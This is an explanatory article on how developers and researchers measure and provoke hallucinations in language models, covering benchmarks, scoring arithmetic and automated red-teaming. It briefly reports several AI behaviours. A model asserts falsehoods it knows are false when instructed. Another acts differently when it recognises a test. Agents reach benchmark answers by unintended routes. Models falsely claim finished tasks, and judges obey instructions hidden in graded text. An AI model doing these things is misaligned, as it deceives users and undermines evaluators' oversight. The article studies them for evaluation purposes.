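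The card also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which it defines as having an "excessively discouraging, dismissive, or moralizing tone toward the user". A reply can have this tone without abstaining or saying anything false. One AI model held about 2,900 test sessions with Sonnet 5, and another scored Sonnet 5's behaviour. Anthropic shows the scores only in a chart and says they are mainly useful for comparing models. Sonnet 5 refused harmless requests about as often as Sonnet 4.6, so the change was not simply an increase in refusals. Anthropic suggests that it may be linked to the reduction in sycophancy. If so, learning not to praise bad business plans might also have made the model too discouraging about good ones.

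## Tests built from questions that models failed

A developer can test every later model on a contractor's question if it keeps the question out of training. In 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions of this kind. The company's trainers, who write and rate its data, searched the web for facts with a single answer that would not change over time. They turned each fact into a question and had several OpenAI models answer it. They kept a question only if at least one of the answers was wrong.

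A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched. To estimate how many faulty questions had survived, OpenAI had a third trainer answer a random sample. Some disagreements with the answer key are the third trainer's mistakes. Suppose the third trainer disagrees with the key on 50 of 1,000 questions and is wrong about 30 of them. The other 20 questions are faulty, so the estimated error rate is 2%. This estimate misses any error that all three trainers share.

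As models improve, faulty questions account for a growing share of their apparent errors, so even a few matter more. In 2025 Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA. They removed near-duplicate questions, balanced the mix of subjects and rechecked answers where sources conflicted.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the corrected version in February 2026. The model did better than earlier Claude models when it used extended thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before answering.

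Public questions also become easier to cheat on, because a model that can search the web may find the answers there. Developers prevent this on the SimpleQA tests when they turn search off. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found 11 cases in which a team of Claude agents had reached the answer in an unintended way. After the company blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, the agents still got eight right.

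### Anthropic's tests of honesty

Anthropic also has 100Q-Hard, a private set of difficult questions written by people. The models answer from memory, and each reply counts as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Keeping the questions private makes it less likely that the answers appeared in a model's training data, but prevents outsiders from checking the answer key.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of results for Anthropic's April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of these questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 39.2% correctly. If the set has 100 questions, as its name suggests, the choice of questions alone could easily explain the two-point gap between Opus and Sonnet. The 19-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus is much harder to explain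 by chance.

In its test of false premises, Anthropic asked about each made-up concept twice, first directly and then as if it were real. It called a model dishonest only if the model rejected the premise the first time and accepted it the second, so a model that is fooled both times is hallucinating but does not count as dishonest. The scores above 96% for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 therefore measure consistency, and a contractor who wants to count hallucinations would have to grade the two answers separately.

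A third test covered 12 languages, including Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian. It used questions from ECLeKTic, a Google dataset based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. The dataset also includes translations of each question, but Anthropic asked each question only in the language of its article. The results therefore show how well a model recalls facts in the language where it probably learned them. The translated questions could have tested whether it still knows an Indonesian fact when asked in German.

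When crowdworkers tried to draw false statements out of the models in conversation, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had the highest win rate for honesty. However, Anthropic allowed up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning in this test and only 16,000 in its other honesty tests, and warns that the difference may distort comparisons with other models. The result also depends on whether the raters checked the facts or chose the reply that sounded more candid. This kind of test goes out of date more slowly than a fixed list of questions, because people can look for new weaknesses in each model.

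In April 2026, Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview still included multilingual questions and false premises. In September, the section on factual hallucinations in its Claude Mythos 5.1 results relied on a single outside test, AA-Omniscience. The testing firm Artificial Analysis created this test, which covers about 40 topics in economically or academically important fields.

### Correct minus incorrect

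Anthropic's main measure on these factual tests is the net score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. Abstentions count as zero. A model that guesses at random on hard questions will usually lose more points than it gains.

The net score can still favour a model that makes more errors. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
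|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Knowledgeable model | 65 | 22 | 13 | 43 |

The knowledgeable model wins by three points although it states more than twice as many falsehoods. It attempted 27 more questions than the cautious model and finished with 15 more correct answers and 12 more errors. If each error lost two points instead of one, the cautious model would win by 30 to 21. The two models tie when the penalty is 1.25 points. A tutor might accept the extra errors in exchange for the extra correct answers, but a pharmacist probably would not.

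When right and wrong answers carry equal weight, answering more questions improves the net score only if more than half of the additional answers are right. The same 50% threshold applies when training uses equal rewards and penalties. When Anthropic encouraged Opus 4.6 to spend more effort on each question, the model gave more correct answers, but also enough additional wrong ones to lower its net score. If most of these answers replaced abstentions, fewer than half of them were right.

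Mythos 5.1 shows a similar pattern. Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 on AA-Omniscience, slightly below its predecessor Mythos 5's score. The difference is within the margin of error, so Mythos 5.1 was wrong about as often as it was right on the questions that it attempted and Mythos 5 declined. A user who can easily check an answer might prefer the newer model, since a guess that is right half the time is a useful start, but a user who takes the answer on trust is worse off.

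A reader also cannot infer the model's error rate from a net score of 0.57. A model would get that score if it answered every question and got 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong, or if it got 67% right, got 10% wrong and declined the rest.

Net scores from different reports may not be comparable either. The results Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 imply a net score of about 0.52 for Mythos 5, but in September the company put the same model slightly above 0.57. The questions, the grading or the model's settings had probably changed. The difference of about 0.05 is larger than many of the differences that developers announce as progress.

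### First for knowledge, fifteenth for avoiding hallucination

Artificial Analysis publishes several measures from the same test. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards, came first on the AA-Omniscience Index, which balances correct answers against invented ones. The model also came first for accuracy but 15th for its non-hallucination rate, which is based on how often a model answers incorrectly when it could have refused or admitted ignorance.

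The rankings differ so much because they divide by different numbers. Accuracy is a share of all the questions. The non-hallucination rate ignores the questions that a model gets right and considers only the rest. It is the share of those on which the model abstained, so the share it got wrong is

wrong ÷ (wrong + declined)

The last column of the table applies the formula to Anthropic's June 2026 figures for four Claude models. Mythos 5, for example, got 20.9% of the questions wrong and declined to answer 5.7%, which gives 20.9 ÷ (20.9 + 5.7), or 79%.

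| Model | Net score | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 14 | 35.0% | About 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 20 | 26.5% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 37 | 21.2% | About 50% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 52 | 20.9% | 79% |

Mythos 5 has the best net score and the fewest wrong answers overall. It failed to produce the right answer to about 27 questions in every 100, and gave a wrong answer to nearly four-fifths of those. Sonnet 5 failed to produce the right answer to about 53 in every 100 and gave a wrong answer to only half of those, but that was still more wrong answers in total.

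The share of all questions that a model gets wrong indicates how many errors to expect. The non-hallucination rate is more useful for narrower purposes, such as deciding whether a model needs more training in when to abstain. It can also mislead, because it falls if a model learns the answers to half of the questions it used to decline and nothing else changes, even though the model makes no new mistakes.

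Fable 5's safeguards make its test results harder to interpret. Software screened each prompt, and when it flagged one about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI engineering, the user got a refusal or an answer from the less capable Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this kept several independent organisations from fully evaluating the model. Some also withheld their private questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and replies for 30 days. On a test of scientific knowledge, a refusal looks like an abstention, and an answer from Opus 4.8 may look like Fable 5's own.

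### Why these scores are not rates for ordinary use

A model that gets 40% of a test wrong may give the public a much smaller share of false answers, because test writers look for questions that models get wrong and most users don't. Suppose 95% of users' questions are about well-known subjects, on which a model is wrong 1% of the time. The other 5% are as obscure as the test, and the model gets 40% of those wrong. Overall, about 3% of its answers are false. If a fifth of the questions were obscure, as they might be for a historian, the figure would be almost 9%. To estimate how often users get false answers, a developer therefore has to know what they ask as well as how the model performs on each kind of question.

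The tests turn off web search, which most chatbots now have, and this usually makes models look less accurate than they are in ordinary use. Reply length has the opposite effect, because a test question asks for a single fact, while a biography might contain 30 claims. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, about 26% of biographies will contain at least one false claim.

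These tests miss some important errors. Mental health specialists at Anthropic read Opus 4.6's replies to people with eating disorders and found that it often recommended the National Eating Disorders Association's helpline, which the association had disconnected in 2023. The model also gave inaccurate information about whether other helplines keep calls confidential. Someone writing trivia questions would be unlikely to ask for a helpline number, though an error there matters far more than a wrong date in a quiz. Anthropic has since changed the chatbot's instructions to direct people to a working service.

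A model can also improve on one kind of hallucination without improving on another. Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers from memory than Mythos 5. But in about 4,100 simulated investigations by other AI models, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was much less likely to misrepresent files, tool outputs or what a user had said, and less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. These results are more relevant than its AA-Omniscience score to someone who mainly uses a model to work on documents.

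Tests of knowledge also do not cover false statements that contradict a model's own beliefs. A test called MASK measures a model's beliefs and then pressures the model to contradict them. Anthropic ran it on 904 prompts and found that Mythos 5.1 contradicted its beliefs more often than other recent Claude models did. When its instructions called for it, Mythos 5.1 was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, the model identified these claims as false but judged that they would do little harm, so teaching it more facts would not prevent such replies.

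Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that testers found their writing clearer than that of earlier versions, which should make errors easier to spot but could also make them more convincing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's findings from experts who assessed biology projects done with Mythos 5.2. The model cited research of "only shallow contextual relevance" and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. The papers it cites may be real and the statements about them true, so a test with one-line answers would not detect these problems.

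Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during simulated conversations. In 43% of them, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect something it did, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema argues that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. These conversations tested the model's conduct, not its knowledge of facts. But a short question about an obscure medal looks much more like a quiz than most requests do, and a model that has learned that quizzes penalise guessing could answer it more cautiously than it would answer an ordinary user.

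### When a test is unfair to the model it was written against

A test built from one model's failures puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 120 that both get wrong. On a test made of A's 200 failures, A scores 0% and B scores 40%, because B answered 80 of those questions correctly. A test made of B's failures would reverse the scores, so the ranking depends on which model the developer chose to attack.

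A would actually score above zero, because models don't always give the same answer twice. If A usually answers a question correctly and got it wrong once by chance, it will probably get it right on the test. This creates another false impression, because A's next version may seem to have learned something when it is only answering as well as A usually does.

SimpleQA's filter was milder than the one in this example, because a question could qualify even if only one of several answers was wrong. But all the answers came from OpenAI's models, so the test may have been somewhat harder for those models than for competitors of similar ability. Humanity's Last Exam reduced this problem by testing questions on models from several developers. Models not used in the filter still have an advantage over those that were, so it is hard to tell how much of a newer model's higher score comes from real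 progress.

Samuel Bowman, then a language researcher at New York University, and George Dahl of Google objected more broadly in 2021 that finding examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a good test. A test should measure a skill, and removing every question that models can already answer may leave much of that skill untested. A history test filtered this way might have hardly any questions about major wars and many about obscure details, such as the middle names of bishops.

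Bowman and Dahl also worried about the incentive this gives developers, because a new model can beat the one used as the filter by making fewer mistakes or just different ones. In the example above, the test includes none of the 80 questions that B got wrong and A got right, so B gets credit for avoiding A's mistakes and loses no points for those 80.

The strongest reply came from "Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP", a paper about the website that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020 to collect questions that fool current models. The paper pointed out that models were reaching high scores on fixed tests within months or a few years, often by exploiting patterns in the wording, while still failing when people used them. It argued that new questions written to fool the latest models would reveal weaknesses that the old tests no longer could, and proposed using them alongside fixed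 tests.

The Dynabench paper accepts that nobody can choose questions in a way that is fair to models that don't exist yet. It proposes using several different models as the filter, on the assumption that good models share enough weaknesses for the group to stand in for future ones, but acknowledges that this is not guaranteed. The assumption is also weaker for hallucinations than for the reading tasks that Dynabench began with. Two models may struggle with the same kind of complicated sentence, but whether each knows a particular bishop's middle name can depend on which web pages its developer collected.

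Bowman and Dahl have the better argument about rankings. The Dynabench researchers are right that failures help show what a model still gets wrong, but that requires only a list of failures, not a comparison between models. A developer who wants both a ranking and a list of failures can ask contractors to write questions on a subject, record every question before any model sees it, and rank models on the whole set. The questions that a model fails can then form a second set for studying its weaknesses. This costs more per failure because many of the questions will be easy, but the ranking will include errors that only one model makes.

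### Hard for models but not for people

A model may also fail a question because the question is badly written or because nobody could be expected to know the answer. Researchers at the University of Maryland developed a measure called AdvScore to separate such questions from those that are hard only for models. They collected answers from both people and models and analyzed them with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method estimates each question's difficulty and each respondent's ability together, so that a correct answer to a hard question counts for more than a correct answer to an easy one.

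In its simplest form, item response theory gives the chance of a correct answer as

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person whose ability is one point above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and a model one point below it has a 27% chance. The gap of 46 percentage points suggests that the question requires something people can do and the model cannot. If the question were four points harder, their chances would fall to about 5% and 1%. Both would nearly always fail, so the result would show little about the difference between them.

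AdvScore is higher when people outperform models by a wide margin, and it also depends on how well a question separates stronger from weaker participants. A question with ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key tends to separate them poorly, because the most knowledgeable people get it wrong as often as everyone else. The researchers used the measure to guide a contest in which people wrote trivia questions meant to stump models but not human teams. They also found that older collections of adversarial questions became less adversarial as models improved. Such a test can therefore become outdated, and a developer can estimate when by giving the questions to new models and comparing their results with those of the same group of people.

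For hallucinations, a fairer comparison between people and models would count how often each gives a false answer. A question about when Dingwall station opened would score low on AdvScore because hardly anyone knows the answer. But most people would say that they didn't know, whereas a model might name a year and an architect. Suppose 5% of people and 10% of models answer correctly, while 10% of people and 70% of models give a false answer. The question is still a good test of hallucination, even though the models answer correctly slightly more often than people do.

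### Looking for rates as well as single failures

A single false answer shows that a model can fail, but not that it often does. The second red-teaming challenge at DEF CON, in August 2024, asked participants for stronger evidence than the first had. They tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a program that screens for harmful content. Participants wrote reports arguing that the system departed from the institute's description of what it was supposed to do. Judges decided whether the evidence was good enough, and successful reports earned a cash reward. The event was mainly about harmful content, but the same approach could work for false statements.

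Suppose a developer's documentation states that a model gives false answers to at most 1% of questions about medicines. A contractor asks 100 such questions and gets one false answer. This doesn't contradict the documentation, because a model with an error rate of exactly 1% would give at least one false answer in 63% of such trials. Five false answers would be much better evidence against the documented rate, since a model with a 1% error rate would give five or more in only about 0.3% of trials.

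The calculation works only if the contractor chooses the questions before seeing any answers. A contractor who tries 20 batches of 100 and reports the worst has about a 7% chance of finding one with five or more errors, even if the documentation is correct. Someone who changes each question until the model gets it wrong has no meaningful error rate to report. Contractors therefore have to define a type of question, sample it fairly and record the correct answers as well as the errors, which is quite different from ordinary stumping.

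In a pilot of ARIA, a programme for assessing the risks and effects of AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined the same applications in three ways. Testers first used prepared prompts to check whether an application did what its developer intended. Red-teamers then tried to make it fail, and in field tests other people used it for everyday tasks. In one scenario, the application had to give travel recommendations based on facts about places and landmarks, so a hallucination might be a recommendation for a museum that doesn't exist or is in another city.

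Red-teaming and field testing make up for each other's weaknesses. If field testers hold 1,000 conversations and an application states a falsehood in 20 of them, the estimated rate is 2%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. But a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in that sample. A red-teamer who suspects that the application confuses towns with the same name could find that failure in an afternoon, although the red-teamer's success rate wouldn't show how many travellers end up in the wrong town.

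Even the field rate applies only to the tasks and people in the study. NIST chose the scenarios, and someone planning a real holiday may ask about places that no tester thought of, or ask in another language. A developer can get closer to the rate in ordinary use by paying contractors to check every factual claim in a random sample of real conversations. This would require the users' permission and enough time for contractors to look up claims that are nearly always true.

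## Software that searches for hallucinations and the work left to people

If a contractor earns $40 an hour and spends 20 minutes on each attempt, an attempt costs about $13. A confirmed failure costs that amount divided by the fooling rate, or about $27 at a fooling rate of 50% and $267 at 5%. These illustrative figures leave out the data firm's fee and the second checker's time, and they assume that attempts take no longer as the model improves.

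The measured time a person needs to make a model fail varies widely. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) timed crowd workers who wrote questions about short passages to fool a reading model. The workers succeeded with 1.86% of their questions and needed 81 minutes (4,863 seconds) for each confirmed failure. At $40 an hour, each failure would cost $54, compared with about $17 for the annotator in the 2022 contest who needed 26 minutes for each success.

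Software makes attempts to induce hallucinations far cheaper. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025), Song, Ding and colleagues spent about $41 to write 20,000 multiple-choice questions and put them to GPT-4o. Their program had a model write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, then looked for paragraphs similar to those that had produced the most errors, and repeated the process 20 times. When they picked paragraphs at random instead, the error rate barely rose.

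In a separate comparison, eight models got an average of 38% of such questions wrong. At that rate, the $41 would have produced about 7,600 errors, at about half a cent each. Many of these errors would concern the same facts, because the program asked each question in several wordings. The models also chose from listed answers, so they had less room to invent anything than a chatbot has.

Five students checked 1,000 of the questions against the paragraphs and found no wrong answers, but up to about 0.3% of the answer key could still be wrong. That hardly matters for a model that gets 38% of the questions wrong. If a model were right 98% of the time, though, those errors could account for about 13% of its apparent failures.

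### One model edits, one answers and one judges

Some programs start with an ordinary prompt and rewrite it until the model hallucinates. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began with 500 prompts that came with a source, such as a news article or a recipe.

The model under test, called the target, first answers the original prompt. A second model, the judge, scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it hallucinates and explains the score. A third model, the editor, rewrites the prompt using the original prompt, the answer and the judge's comments. The target answers the rewritten prompt, and the judge scores the new answer. From the second round of editing onward, the target also receives the judge's comments on its last answer and an instruction to hallucinate less. The search stops when the score falls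 twice in a row or after five rounds, and the program keeps the prompt that led to the highest score.

Lee and colleagues ran this search twice on each prompt, once to make the target add claims that the source didn't support and once to make it misread or reason wrongly about the source. In the baseline set-up, Mistral-7B, a small model, was both target and editor, and a small Llama model was the judge. Across the 1,000 runs, the judge scored the final answer as strong hallucination in 77.2% of searches for added claims and 74.2% of searches for misreadings. In one run, the answer to the original prompt scored 0. After the editor changed the prompt, the target gave steps for adopting a child in Ohio that were not in the source, and this answer scored 100.

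The judge's scores overstate what the search found. A second, more detailed check, also done by a model, found unsupported claims in only 577 of the 1,000 answers. The editor had also changed many of the tasks, most often by cutting source text from the prompt or removing instructions such as a warning to avoid unsupported claims. If a contractor deleted the key sentence from an article and then reported the model for not finding it, a reviewer would reject the task.

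Lee and colleagues therefore screened for prompts that made sense, preserved the source, could still be answered from it and didn't ask for outside information. Only 219 prompts passed, and 89 of those still led to unsupported claims. If the screen covered all 1,000 prompts, about one run in eleven produced a failure that a developer could use with some confidence. The screen may have been too strict, since an expert who read 50 prompts judged that 35 could be answered from the source and didn't ask for outside information.

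Confirming the failures costs money even when the software is cheap. If a person spent 20 minutes on each of the 219 prompts, the checking would take 73 hours. At $40 an hour, it would cost $2,920, or about $33 for each of the 89 failures. Each check may take less time if a source is supplied, or more if the fact is obscure.

The success rate also depends on the judge. When Lee and colleagues replaced the Llama judge with a small Qwen model, it fell from 71% to 46% for added claims and from 66% to 39% for misreadings.

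### Similar totals, different failures

Lee and colleagues also gave 200 of the prompts written against Mistral-7B to four other models. For each of the five models, between 107 and 114 prompts scored at least 80. But the models failed on different prompts. The correlation between any two models' scores was 0.04 to 0.19, and only 20 prompts scored at least 80 for all five.

A developer therefore can't assume that failures found in one model will show where another model fails. Some of the difference may be chance, because a model can answer the same prompt well one time and badly the next. Mistral-7B itself reached 80 on only 107 of these 200 prompts (54%), while 76% of the answers the search had kept reached that score. Keeping the highest of several scores probably made the search look more successful than it was.

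Most of the target models were small or old, and the best known was GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. The results show that the method works on such models, but not how often it would succeed against models from late 2026. Lee and colleagues also state that their scores measure how a model performs under deliberate pressure, not how often it hallucinates in ordinary use.

Researchers have begun to run similar searches on newer models. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that used both images and text on models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

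### Changing the wording without changing the question

A search is more informative if the edited prompt still asks the same question. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier methods that inserted gibberish, told the model to answer falsely or altered the question. For example, a model has not hallucinated if it gives a different value for p when "24 = 2p" is changed to "24 = 3p".

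Their program asks one model to reword a question, producing versions such as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" It keeps the versions that make a chosen wrong answer more likely, and a checking model removes any that change the meaning. The program then rewords the best of the remaining versions again. On 347 multiple-choice questions, it raised the success rate against a small Qwen model from 10% to 37%. A question counted as a success if any of 30 tries produced both a wrong choice and a hallucinated explanation. The successful prompts tended to be longer and to use more varied words.

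The checking model flagged almost none of the final prompts as having changed the meaning. But when two people reviewed a sample, one rejected 23% of the rewordings the model had passed and the other rejected 32%. The model never rejected a rewording that either person accepted, so a developer could let software do the first sort and have people read only what passes.

The targets in that study were also small or old. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) tested ten models, some of them newer, on questions about supplied text. Rewording a question reduced GPT-5-mini's faithfulness to the text by up to 50%. However, two of the search methods steered the model towards the reply "Unable to answer". That reply is unhelpful when the text contains the answer, but it is an abstention, so part of the measured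 loss may not be hallucination.

### People who gave a search its measure of falsehood

A search needs a method for recognising false answers, and it will exploit any flaw in that method. Suppose a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each good answer. If the program tries ten versions of a prompt and the target answers all of them well, the judge still has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one answer. The program will keep that prompt and report a failure.

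For *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), Casper, Lin and colleagues collected 20,000 statements from a 2022 version of GPT-3. Contractors hired through Surge AI, who earned at least $20 an hour, labelled the statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge or neither. Each statement received labels from two contractors. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and used it to reward another model for writing prompts that led GPT-3 to produce statements classified as false.

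The share of GPT-3's statements that the classifier rated false rose from 30% to 74%. The prompts were mostly about American politics, and many of the replies were garbled rather than clearly false. The search still did better than two searches that didn't use the human labels. One used a classifier trained on an existing collection of true and false claims. The other used labels from the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which matched the human labels on only 54% of the statements. Both learned to produce text that their classifiers rated false, but it was mostly violent, abusive or meaningless.

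The two contractors who labeled the statements agreed on only 60.5% of them, and in 11.7% of cases one called a statement true and the other called it false. They also judged what a typical person would believe instead of looking up the facts. As a result, the myth that camels store water in their humps is labeled true, and the fact that the blue whale is the largest animal ever to have lived is labeled neither true nor false. This method could help a search find blatant falsehoods, but not a wrong date for Dingwall station.

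The labels are a one-off expense. If each of the 40,000 took 30 seconds, they would cost about $6,700 at $20 an hour, and the program could then generate any number of prompts. It still needed a reward for variety, because without one, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. A contractor might similarly reuse a trick that works.

### Software that suggests questions to people

Bartolo and colleagues instead left the final wording to people. Crowd workers received a Wikipedia passage and a question suggested by a model. They could accept the question, edit it, ask for another or write their own. They earned a bonus if the reading model answered the question incorrectly, and three other people checked each question.

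The most productive version suggested an answer as well as a question, and chose questions that the reading model had already got wrong.

| | Fooling rate | Time per confirmed failure | Cost at $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working without suggestions | 1.86% | 4,863 seconds | $54 |
| People with suggested questions and answers | 9.46% | 668 seconds | $7 |

The costs are based on the writers' time and exclude the three checkers' pay. The work was also easier to check than most hallucination tasks, because every answer was in the passage.

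The workers who produced failures fastest did not produce the best training data for every purpose. Bartolo and colleagues trained a new model on 2,000 questions from each version. The model trained on unaided workers' questions scored 58.8 out of 100 on a group of reading tests from other sources, compared with 55.2 for the model trained on the fastest workers' questions. On the hardest adversarial test, the model trained on the fastest workers' questions did better, scoring 30.3 to the other's 26.9. A developer who pays only for speed may therefore get a narrower set of failures.

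### Comparing people with software

A fair comparison would give contractors and a program the same model and the same budget, have the same experts check their results, and count how many different hallucinations each found. Such comparisons are hard to find for falsehoods, but the general literature on red-teaming offers broader judgments. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that manual searches can find important failures but cover only a small part of the possible prompts and are hard to reproduce. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) makes a similar point about cost, and describes mixed systems in which people select the most relevant attacks or discard those unlikely to work.

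These arguments are mainly about safety and harmful output. For hallucinations, the advantage of automation depends on whether software can also check the answers. Recent tests suggest it can do some of this checking if it has good material to check against.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compares human raters with GPT-5.4 on answers from a small model that advises students about policies. GPT-5.4 saw the same source text as the small model. Answers were scored from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4's average score for whether the source supported an answer was 1.67, close to the human average of 1.63, but its average for correctness was higher, at 1.44 against 1.24. GPT-5.4 and the human raters agreed less on individual answers than the averages suggest. Their agreement was 0.40 for support and only 0.14 for correctness, on a measure where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

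A judge model that has the official answer can make the opposite mistake and mark correct answers wrong. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers reviewed GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. They had the official answers and relevant documents, so they didn't need legal expertise. They agreed with the judge 88.3% of the time. But the judge marked 37.9% of the answers wrong, and the researchers considered more than a quarter of those correct (10.8% of all answers). Often the judge had rejected an answer that was accurate but less detailed than the official one.

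*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes the same two tendencies. Judges without a reference answer give too much credit to wrong answers and so miss hallucinations. Judges with one reject correct answers that are missing from the reference, and so report hallucinations that never happened.

People can correct for this without checking everything. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that most systems treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or patch them with rules of thumb, and proposes including the judge's error rates in the calculation. In its simplest form, the correction is

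true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 answers. People check a random sample and find that the judge catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. That is enough to estimate the model's true hallucination rate, which is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 9.3%. But before the flagged answers can be used as training data, someone still has to find the roughly 450 good ones among the 1,200.

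### From writing thousands of items to checking a few

Research projects now use people for a smaller part of the search. The table shows who did what in four of them.

| Project | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Bartolo and colleagues, 2021 | More than 1,500 crowd workers helped to write and check 40,000 questions | Suggested questions and showed whether they fooled a model |
| Casper and colleagues, 2023 | Contractors labelled 20,000 statements twice | Learned from the labels and wrote the prompts |
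| Song and colleagues, 2025 | Five students checked 1,000 questions | Chose the subjects, wrote the questions and marked the answers |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | An expert rescored 50 answers, and others checked small samples | Edited the prompts and judged the answers |

Four projects with different aims can't establish a trend in employment, and researchers have smaller budgets than AI companies. OpenAI still had thousands of contractors in September 2026. But some commercial projects, such as Handshake AI's, already ask specialists for solutions and rubrics as well as prompts. As contractors find fewer failures each week, developers have more reason to use software to find them and to pay specialists for solutions and rubrics that can be reused on thousands of answers.

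### What people still add

One argument for human work is that people know things the judge doesn't, and there is still some evidence for this with current models. *AlphaEval* (2026), which tested AI agents on tasks from real businesses, found that when a search failed to return current information, models used outdated facts and gave no warning. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 named the wrong funding round for the company Harvey AI. A judge that had learned the same outdated fact might accept the answer, while someone who followed the company would notice the error.

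The argument for paying experts is weaker when the answer is easy to find online, because a judge with web search can look it up. It is also weaker for difficult reasoning. When physicists reviewed questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, they often found that the question or the human answer key was wrong. Paying an expert is easiest to justify when the answer depends on a record the software can't open, or on practical experience that nobody has written down. Even then, a contractor who secretly asks a chatbot adds none of this knowledge, which is one reason firms ban the practice.

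People may also have a better sense than software of what users ask. Software that deletes half the source can make a model fail without producing a question anyone would send. But developers can start a search from real users' conversations, if they have permission, instead of relying on contractors' intuition. People are more useful for deciding whether an edited prompt still means the same thing, as Liang and colleagues' two reviewers did, and for noticing what the software never looked for. In *AlphaEval*, agents researching AI start-ups searched for the sector in general and found mostly successful funding announcements. None searched for failures or bankruptcies unprompted.

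Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. Casper and colleagues added the label "neither" only after seeing that many of GPT-3's statements were opinions or too vague to be true or false. A model can draft a rule for what counts as an error, but the developer has to choose one that suits the product.

Experts do not always apply a rule consistently. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The lowest scorer objected that the candidate hadn't cited the decisive section of the law, while another thought the section was implicit. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro scored the answer between 5.5 and 6. Their closer agreement doesn't make them right, because models can share a mistake. Their scores also don't show the disagreement about whether the candidate had to name the section.

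*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) argues that a grader should apply a stated standard and justify the result, not just agree with human graders. It also notes that AI judges tend to favour long answers and can follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading. For a hallucination project, a stated standard could require the judge to quote the false claim and the evidence against it. A person could then check the evidence, and the project would need an expert only when the evidence was unclear or the standard didn't cover the case.
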